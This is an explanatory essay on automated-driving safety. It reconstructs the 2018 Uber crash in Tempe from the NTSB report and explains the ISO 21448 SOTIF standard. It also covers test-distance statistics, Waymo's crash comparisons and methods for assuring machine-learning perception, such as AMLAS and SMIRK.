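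### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

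The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The crash therefore illustrates SOTIF well, but it doesn't test the standard, because it happened ten months before ISO published the first version and the 2022 standard covers only systems in series-production vehicles.

The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. From then on, the classification came mainly from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

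| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
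| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked Herzberg until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, which shows an insufficiency of perception. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is a plausible triggering condition, although the NTSB did not determine which feature of the scene caused the misclassification.

The predictions show an insufficiency of specification. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It assumed that an object classified as "other" was stationary, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. The design did not include crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal, so even with a correct classification, the software could predict such a path only by tracking the pedestrian without interruption. If it had kept the earlier positions, it might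 have inferred that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane, whatever the label. Salay and Czarnecki's advice to detect obstacles, not only pedestrians, rests on a similar idea.

A second gap in the specification concerned the brakes. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then suppressed braking for one second so that the system could check that the danger was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Even after the delay, the system could brake at its maximum of 7 m/s² only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. If braking could only make the collision less severe, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, which was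 more than the time left.

Uber and the engineers in the drinks-can example had the same concern, and both responded by taking braking authority away from the system. One objective of the 2019 text is to estimate how each such measure affects the intended function. A complete estimate for Uber's delay would have included the risk of the car hitting people at nearly full speed if the operator was not watching.

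The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

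The 2022 standard calls this kind of inattention indirect misuse. It leaves nobody to correct the car when it behaves dangerously, but it does not cause the dangerous behaviour. Direct misuse helps to cause it, for example when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. ISO's example of indirect misuse involves a motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the driver must be inattentive, one triggering condition must make the car steer wrongly, and another must stop the camera from detecting the inattention.

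One triggering condition was enough in Uber's car, because nothing in it responded to the operator's inattention. A camera pointed at the operator, but it gave no warning and supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also replaced its crews of two with single operators in autumn 2017. The misuse was foreseeable, since Uber's occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and are more likely to miss failures when they are rare. It had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in a May 2016 crash in Williston, Florida.

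The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

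The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's changes after the crash match the options in the SOTIF loop quite closely. The company improved the function by making the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake even if braking can only soften a collision. It restricted the function by cutting the maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. To improve supervision, it brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away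 for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

### Machine learning, from Annex G to Annex D

Uber's classifier belongs to the kind of component for which Salay and Czarnecki had missed detailed guidance in the SOTIF drafts. ISO's 2019 specification contains some, in a two-page annex called "Implications for off-line training". Annex G, which is not binding, describes how developers train a model before it goes into the car:

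1. They collect data from planned tests, simulation and ordinary driving.
2. People annotate the data, for instance by marking cars and road edges, and others may check the annotations.
3. A training program sets the parameters of the model.
4. The developers test the model on the training data, against criteria such as acceptable rates of false alarms and misses.
5. They test it again on a second database, which they have collected and annotated separately.

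The fifth step addresses the danger that a model learns coincidental patterns, like the network in Salay and Czarnecki's example that recognises darkness instead of pedestrians. Developers commonly test a network only on pictures held back from the collection used to train it. Those pictures share the pattern, so the network passes. A separate collection is more likely to expose the problem if the developers do not repeat the habits that caused it.

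Annex G also recommends checking each step of the training process for possible sources of bias, using a method that manufacturers apply to production processes. Developers should consider how varied the vehicles, drivers, routes and driving conditions are, and how the annotators work. The annex's warnings about biased data and coincidental patterns both cite a 2017 article by Koopman and Wagner, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety: An Interdisciplinary Challenge*. The annex does not specify how much data is enough, how to measure its variety or what error rate is acceptable.

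In the 2022 standard, this material moved to Annex D. Section D.2 is titled "Implications for machine learning", according to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), and took up about six pages in ISO's 2021 draft. The free preview of the final standard does not include the section's text, but the bibliography suggests where its new ideas came from. It keeps Koopman and Wagner's article and adds work on how networks can express uncertainty, how people can interpret a network's decisions, and "Clever Hans" predictors, which give correct answers for the wrong reasons. These are named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

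The final standard also names AI in its overview of causes of hazards. A separate row, absent from the 2021 draft, assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448. Other parts changed as well:

| Subject | 2019 specification | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automation levels | 1 and 2; higher levels might need additional measures | 1 to 5 |
| Misuse | Covered, without separate names for the two kinds | Direct and indirect |
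| Remote operators | Not mentioned in the scope | Included where they can affect safety |
| After release | No separate clause | Clause 13 on the operation phase |
| Length | 54 pages | About 180 pages |

The wider range of automation levels is probably the most demanding change, because at Level 4 engineers can no longer deal with a triggering condition by handing control to the driver.

### What the areas cannot measure, and what SOTIF leaves out

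The 2019 text calls the areas a "mental model" and suggests imagining the size of each as its share of scenarios. Nobody can measure that share directly, because Area 3 consists of scenarios that nobody has identified, and even known scenarios are hard to count without a natural unit. One table lists factors for building scenarios, including seven kinds of weather and 17 kinds of roadside object. Choosing one entry from each of its eight groups gives about 22 million combinations, and the text notes that the table is incomplete. The table includes night-time and a pedestrian walking across, but not a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

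Even a count of hazardous scenarios would not show how much risk they pose, because one that drivers meet every day is worse than a thousand that they hardly ever meet. Developers can estimate how often hazardous behaviour occurs per kilometre of driving, but that measures the risk on the roads they tested, not the size of Area 3. When a developer argues that Area 3 is "sufficiently small", an assessor has to judge how thoroughly the developer searched for hazardous scenarios.

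SOTIF does not cover the faults that belong to ISO 26262, attacks on the car's security, or direct harm from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. It is also not meant for established systems such as airbags. Because SOTIF excludes attacks, whether it covers a misleading image depends more on intent than on what the sensor receives. For example, the 2019 text covers a picture of a running child that some areas paint on the road to make drivers slow down, because it may also fool a camera. If someone painted the same picture to make automated cars brake, it would presumably count as an attack.

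SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate abuse, and the boundary between them is unclear. In the 2019 text, abuse means intentionally altering the system. In its lane-keeping example, developers add a sensor that detects whether the driver is holding the wheel. Testers find that only an intentional alteration of the steering wheel can deceive the sensor, so the developers exclude this as abuse, however many drivers might do it. The 2022 standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which seems broader. Yet it counts a passenger unbuckling a seat belt in a moving automated car as misuse, even though people do that on purpose. A company could use the 2022 wording to argue that an operator who watches television is abusing the system, and leave the problem out of its analysis.

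Defenders of the framework can reply that it is valuable for the work it requires. Engineers have to write down the limits they know of, look for scenarios that expose them, set a criterion before they test, and justify every hazard they leave in place. The Tempe crash supports this reply, because Uber already knew of the danger from people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for these encounters. The scenario was in Area 2 for the people who trained the operators, but the software's design did not account for it. A company that followed the loop would have had to add the scenario to the specification, and then improve the software, restrict the tests or explain why the risk was acceptable.

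## How much test driving can show that unknown dangers are rare

SOTIF relies partly on long test drives to find unknown hazardous scenarios. Annex B of ISO's 2019 specification shows how to set the distance, using the example of an emergency brake that sometimes activates for no reason. ISO has since withdrawn the specification, but the 2022 standard keeps a version of the example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reworks the example.

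### From rear-end collisions to a tolerable rate

Annex B assumes that the public accepts the present rate of rear-end collisions, so a car with automatic braking must not expose its user to a higher one. Analysts multiply the number of passenger cars, *N*, by the average distance each travels in a year, *K*, and divide by *A*<sub>v</sub>, the number of rear-end collisions a year on roads with speed limit *v*. The result, *NK*/*A*<sub>v</sub>, is the average distance per collision.

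Most false activations do not end in a collision, because the driver behind brakes in time. To find the share that do, analysts simulate two cars travelling at the same speed. The front car brakes for no reason, and the simulation draws the gap and the rear driver's reaction time from known distributions. The simulated brake works between 5 and 80 km/h and can slow the car by at most 50 km/h. An activation counts as hazardous if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

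The tolerable distance between false activations is the distance per collision multiplied by the share of false activations that cause a collision. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that there is one rear-end collision per 10 million km and that 5% of false activations cause one. The tolerable rate is then one false activation per 500,000 km, or 20 per 10 million km, one of which ends in a collision.

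Analysts also apply an assurance coefficient, *C*<sub>a</sub>, so that the test distance is not too short. Traffic statistics include collisions in which the driver in front braked for a good reason, and these collisions provide little evidence about false alarms. The 2022 standard instead uses two factors: a safety margin above 1 and a correction below 1 for justified braking.

A brake that only just meets this target still causes one extra collision per 10 million km. The total stays the same only if the brake prevents as many collisions as it causes. Betschinske and colleagues note that emergency brakes typically cannot prevent every rear-end collision, and suggest a further factor to allow for this.

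### The rule of three

Annex B treats the tolerable distance, here 500,000 km, as the amount of driving to collect. Driving that far without a false activation is weak evidence that the rate is tolerable. If false activations occur independently at a constant average rate λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. A brake with exactly the tolerable rate would therefore complete 500,000 km without a false activation 37% of the time. Annex C gives the general formula, and in its terms the test has a confidence of 63%.

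For 95% confidence, engineers need a distance that such a brake would have only a 5% chance of covering without a false activation. Setting e<sup>−λ*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three: if there are no false activations in *n* kilometres, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/*n*. The test in the example needs 1.5 million km without a false activation for 95% confidence, or 2.3 million km for 99%. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, according to Betschinske and colleagues.

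Engineers can also plan a longer test that allows a few events:

| False activations allowed | Distance for 95% confidence, in multiples of the tolerable distance | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.4 million km |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.1 million km |

Testers have to choose the row of the table before they start. If they plan for no events, see one and then extend the test, a bad brake has a second chance of passing by luck.

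Even a brake that is ten times better than required, with an average of one false activation every 5 million km, has a 26% chance of producing one within 1.5 million km and failing the test. Developers therefore need a product far better than the target to be reasonably sure of passing.

The test drive must also resemble ordinary use. Annex B's sample plan has 35% of the driving at night and 5% in snow. A million kilometres on dry motorways would be far enough for the calculation but would reveal little about manhole covers in a wet suburb.

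### The same rule applied to deaths

Deaths are rarer than false activations. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

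This is a lower limit because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, so the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study. There are 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

The calculation assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk and that the human fatality rate is known exactly. In that rate, Kalra and Paddock included motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as the average road user. Without them the rate would be lower, and showing that the cars match it would take more test driving.

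They concluded that developers cannot prove that autonomous vehicles are safe by test driving alone before selling them. Their calculation supports this for deaths, but it does not rule out useful road tests of more frequent events, which is why Annex B counts false activations. In the invented example, engineers who counted collisions instead would have to drive 30 million km.

### When the test ends in a failure

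Suppose the brake activates falsely after 300,000 km. The engineers find the cause, correct it and want to test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that starting again from zero can be too lenient, even though the engineers give up all credit for the kilometres already driven.

Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted 99% confidence that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. One failure raises the total to 6,635, whenever it occurs. Software that fails in the 1,000th emergency must therefore handle another 5,635 correctly, about 1,000 more than in the original test. Simply restarting the original test would ignore the early failure, which is evidence of poor software. If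 the failure comes in the 4,602nd emergency, the software must handle only 2,033 more.

In the braking example, a false activation after 300,000 km would require about 2.1 million further kilometres instead of 1.5 million. In its 2019 specification, ISO cites Littlewood and Wright and warns that an early problem can require more additional testing than a restart from zero. Simple restarts also give a brake repeated chances to pass without being improved. A brake with exactly the tolerable rate of false activations would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

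Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter rule, based on what the user will experience. Engineers might require a 99% probability that a car drives its next 15,000 km, roughly a year's use, without a false activation. Under Littlewood and Wright's assumptions, this takes 1.485 million km of test driving without a false activation. If one occurs, the required total rises to 2.98 million km, so the additional driving is longer than the original test even if the false activation happened in the last kilometre.

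Neither rule gives credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the total risk, and it may have been very little. A repair can also introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that their rules do not cover this case, because they assumed that the failure rate never gets worse.

Software updates therefore complicate any count of test distance, because miles driven with the old version are, strictly, evidence only about that version. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly, and retraining a neural network can change all of its weights. A developer who updates the software every month and resets the count each time would have to drive all 275 million miles within a month. Keeping the old miles in the count requires a separate argument that the update made nothing worse.

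### Many dangers, each of them rare

How much a repair helps depends on how the risk is divided among the dangers. Compare two invented brakes, each with one false activation per 500,000 km:

- The first has three triggers, such as a certain kind of bridge, and each occurs once per 1.5 million km. A test drive of 1.5 million km will reveal about two of them on average, and repairing those removes roughly two thirds of the risk.
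- The second has 10,000 triggers, and each occurs once per 5 billion km. The same drive again produces about three false activations, almost certainly from three different triggers. Repairing all three lowers the total risk by 0.03%.

This is the rare-event problem. In the second case the engineers work just as hard and report just as many repairs, but about six new surprises will appear in the next three million kilometres. Littlewood and Wright cite evidence that the contributions of individual software faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. Traffic produces many odd combinations of objects, weather and behaviour, so a perception system may well be closer to the second brake than the first.

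Engineers can get some idea of which case they face by checking how often the causes of dangerous events repeat. If most events have a cause they have already seen, they have probably found most of the risk. If nearly every event has a new cause, most of the risk is still in Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, no matter how many problems they have fixed.

### Ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, rated ten ways to reduce the test-driving distance needed. Continental funded the work. They found shortcomings in all ten, and none could completely replace road testing. They say the ratings are their own judgement, but they give specific reasons for them.

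Scenario-based testing uses a track or simulation to test how the car handles chosen situations, such as a pedestrian in low sun, without the uneventful kilometres in between. To turn the results into a rate per kilometre, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs, and they can't test a situation that nobody has thought of.

Testers could also choose difficult routes and correct for that choice afterwards. If snow makes up 1% of ordinary driving but 20% of the test, each false activation in snow counts as one twentieth of an activation. The mathematics is well established, but a real route differs from the average in many ways at once, and Betschinske and colleagues found no study that used the method to justify a specific reduction in road testing.

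Simulation can cover enormous distances at little cost. ISO's 2019 specification lets developers split the required distance between real and simulated driving, but sets no ratio. Simulated kilometres count as evidence only to the extent that the simulated sensors fail when real ones would, and engineers can establish that only by comparing the simulation with real driving. Betschinske and colleagues rated simulated fleet driving as not yet ready to replace real driving.

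Using independent channels could reduce the amount of test driving the most. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A camera, a lidar and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A cautious estimate adds one to each miss count and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

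The car fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, we can estimate the probability of this by multiplying the miss probabilities for each of the three pairs of sensors and adding the results, which gives about 11/1002², or 1 in 91,000. Engineers who tested the car as a whole would need around 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, about 100 times as many.

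The estimate relies mainly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The probability of a failure is then about 1 in 9,000, ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has only a 10% chance of containing such a case. The small sample that makes the method attractive is therefore too small to check this assumption. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures. ISO's 2019 specification also requires engineers to take any dependence into account.

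The BMW framework combines several of these methods. Engineers first set a limit on the total risk and list the scenarios in which the car could cause harm. For each scenario, they collect data on two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the lane, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing a sensor's true miss rate, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A simulation draws values for both many thousands of times to estimate how often people would be hurt and how badly. Sensitivity analysis identifies the uncertain values that affect the result most, so engineers know what to measure next. After release, they monitor the cars on the road.

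Werling and colleagues developed their method because they found ISO 21448 vague where they most needed guidance. At Level 2 the driver serves as a backup, so a lane-keeping system might be allowed one failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can demonstrate. At Level 3 that backup is limited, and engineers must divide the allowed failure rate for the whole car into requirements for its parts. ISO 21448 requires this but gives no method for doing it. Werling and colleagues use illustrative numbers, so outsiders can check their method but not BMW's result.

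The last reply concerns what developers know before the first test drive. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's accident-free miles. Nobody would build an autonomous car without extensive precautions, so the realistic question is how much test driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

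Suppose, as an invented example, that a brake activates falsely either once per 500,000 km, which is the tolerable rate, or once per 5 million km. Engineers who consider the two rates equally likely need about 1.6 million km without a false activation to be 95% sure that the brake has the lower rate. Engineers who are already 90% sure of this need only 415,000 km.

The saving is only as reliable as the 90% figure. Betschinske and colleagues know of no standard method for deriving such a figure from design reviews and experience with earlier models, and they recommend that engineers start from a neutral assumption until there is one.

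### What driverless fleets have recorded

Ten years after the RAND report, one company has almost driven the distance that looked out of reach, though with paying passengers, not as a test before release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

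| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

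If the human figures are exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries and deaths it is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it is based on three events. Both intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the comparison, such as a wrong correction for unreported crashes. Such errors would have to be very large to explain reductions this large.

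Rear-end crashes, which false braking can cause, show the smallest improvement. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the expected 169. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96%. The published counts do not separate out rear-end crashes in which the taxi was hit from behind.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, although the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents the city as an exception.

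None of this settles how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance falls just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher than the human rate. A single death would raise the upper bound on Waymo's rate to 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

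The national rate is also a poor match, since it includes motorways and motorcycles. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's taxis drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could die, so a fleet that often drives empty would have fewer deaths on board even if it drove no better.

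## 2017 to 2024: research on training data and on arguing that a trained model is safe

Road tests alone cannot show that a trained detector is safe before its release, so developers also need evidence from how they build it. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification to check it against, only labelled examples. From 2017 on, researchers concluded that because the examples stand in for a specification, engineers should develop the dataset as carefully as they would write one, by stating what it must contain, designing it, checking it and keeping it up to date. Engineers would then treat a group of people missing from the data as a missing requirement, and a wrong label as an incorrect requirement.

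### A safety argument for a perception network

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, outlined an assurance argument for a neural network that finds objects in camera images. The argument's main claim is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detection is acceptable. To make this testable, engineers set performance requirements, such as how far away and how precisely the network must locate a person, and how often it may miss someone or raise a false alarm. The paper doesn't set the values because they depend on the rest of the car, including its brakes and other sensors. Engineers also record their assumptions, for instance that the camera's resolution is high enough to show a person 100 m away.

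The argument then turns five known causes of poor performance into claims that need evidence:

| Claim | How a pedestrian detector could violate it |
|---|---|
| The training data reflect the environment | Hardly any pictures show a child running into the road |
| The network copes with changes in the environment | Fashions in clothing change after training |
| It behaves consistently in critical situations | A tiny change to a picture makes it overlook a person |
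| It tolerates differences between the training computer and the car | The car filters its camera images differently |
| It tolerates changes to the car | A new model carries the camera at a different height |

Burton and colleagues expected each claim to need several kinds of evidence, including measures of how well the data cover the possible situations, tests, and images that highlight which pixels influenced the model's output. The car can also run simple checks while driving, such as whether a person detected in one frame is still detected in the next.

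This was a plan for an argument, and many of the verification techniques it needed did not exist yet. It is also only as complete as its list of causes. But it let an assessor examine whether the evidence shows that a particular network is good enough for a particular car, which is more useful than examining the graded tables of ISO 26262.

### Four properties of a dataset

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed two decades of research and proposed four properties that a dataset should have. Here they are with invented examples and simple measures for a pedestrian detector:

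| Property | Example of a dataset that lacks it | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: matches the intended use | Pictures from a different camera on foreign roads | Share of pictures that fit the ODD and the car's camera |
| Complete: covers the conditions and their combinations | Pictures of children and of night, but none of children at night | Share of listed combinations with enough pictures |
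| Balanced: contains enough of each kind | 50,000 pedestrians, of whom 40 push a bicycle | Number of pictures in each group |
| Accurate: has correct measurements and labels | Annotators overlooked people in dark clothes | Share of pictures on which two annotators disagree |

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) also uses people pushing bicycles as an example. Because such pedestrians have caused failures before, the developers in the example require enough pictures of them and count the pictures as evidence.

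Balance is the easiest property to check because it only takes counting. Completeness requires comparing the data with the outside world. Ashmore and colleagues separate the inputs a model may receive in normal operation from those it may receive when another part fails or someone attacks it. A fly on the camera lens belongs to the first group and a cracked lens to the second. SOTIF and ISO 26262 divide hazards in roughly the same way. Developers can look for large regions of possible inputs that contain no samples, but Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness over the operating conditions as an unsolved problem.

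Training data is also hard to label accurately because some cases are ambiguous, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Unless the developers settle such cases in advance, different annotators will label them differently, and the model will be trained on inconsistent data.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York built on this survey to develop a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to a camera-based stop-sign detector. Developers finish each of the method's six stages by filling in a template for one part of the safety argument.

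1. Scope. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the detector must contribute. In the example, it must detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.
2. Requirements. They translate this into terms that suit machine learning. Here the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines misses, false alarms and errors of position. It must reach this score in all the listed conditions, such as rain, fog and glare.
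3. Data. They write requirements for each of the four properties and collect three datasets, for development, internal testing and independent verification. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also adds synthetic pictures because too few show heavy rain.
4. Learning. The developers train many candidate models, record the reason for each decision in a log, and choose a model that balances misses against false alarms.
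5. Verification. A separate team tests the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen. These data should include a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. For some small disturbances, mathematical proof can supplement the tests.
6. Deployment. Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a compressed version of the model may perform worse. They also plan how to monitor it in use.

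Developers often return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. The method's main strength is that an assessor can trace a data requirement back to a hazard. Its weakest step is probably the one from the three requirements in stage 1 to a single score in stage 2, because a detector that misses more can still reach the same score by raising fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developers to show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements.

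They also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective. Nobody has yet established how much a given improvement in completeness reduces risk on the road. The method is mainly for supervised learning, and the 2025 paper distinguishes the components it covers from generative AI such as large language models.

### Counting combinations

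One data requirement in the stop-sign example is to include samples of every viable combination of six conditions. Each condition has three or four values, which makes up to 1,728 combinations. For a pedestrian detector, suppose the six conditions are weather, light, distance, clothing, posture and how much of the person is hidden, with four values each. That makes 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would total 409,600.

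Pairwise coverage requires fewer pictures. Every pair of values from different conditions, such as "rain" and "dark coat", must appear together at least once. The six conditions form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 240. Each picture covers 15 of these combinations, so about 20 well-chosen pictures can cover them all.

In general, *n* conditions with *v* values each have C(*n*, *t*) × *v*<sup>*t*</sup> combinations of *t* values, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *n* conditions. Coverage is the share of these that the dataset contains:

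| Combinations of | Total | Most that 20 pictures can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 240 | 240 (100%) |
| Three values | 1,280 | 400 (31%) |
| All six values | 4,096 | 20 (0.5%) |

Pairwise coverage works well if one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. But suppose the detector misses only people in dark coats at night in the rain. It may handle dark coats at night in dry weather, and dark coats in the rain by day, so a test set that covers every pair can easily fail to reveal the problem. Covering every triple would take at least 64 pictures, still far fewer than 4,096.

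Coverage is also a poor measure of how often the detector fails. Even 20 randomly chosen pictures without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 15%, by the rule of three.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

Companies rarely publish safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, and the researchers also published the code and data.

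SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. A further check, which the team calls a safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes this check. The team deliberately limited the ODD to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

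The team generated its pictures by moving eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, at various speeds, angles and distances. It also sent five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road to test for false alarms. The developers trained the network on figures of two men and a woman. Engineers from another company verified it on three figures not used in training: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

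| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone raised too many false alarms. The safety cage solved this but made SMIRK miss far more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but for the last row this depends on which limit applies. The list of requirements allows repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With its safety cage, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

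The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a simple shape in the 13 scenarios that contained one.

The 25 scenarios that Borg and colleagues chose from 2,430 combinations cannot provide the complete pairwise coverage that the paper claims, because six figures and five directions of movement make 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list includes 21 of the 30. The child never moves straight towards the car. Only the businesswoman does, and the car hit her at almost full speed, although it probably could not have stopped in the 20 m available.

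The article acknowledges other gaps. Almost nothing in the simulated landscape varies except the clouds, so the network had little training in ignoring harmless objects. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The safety cage is unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

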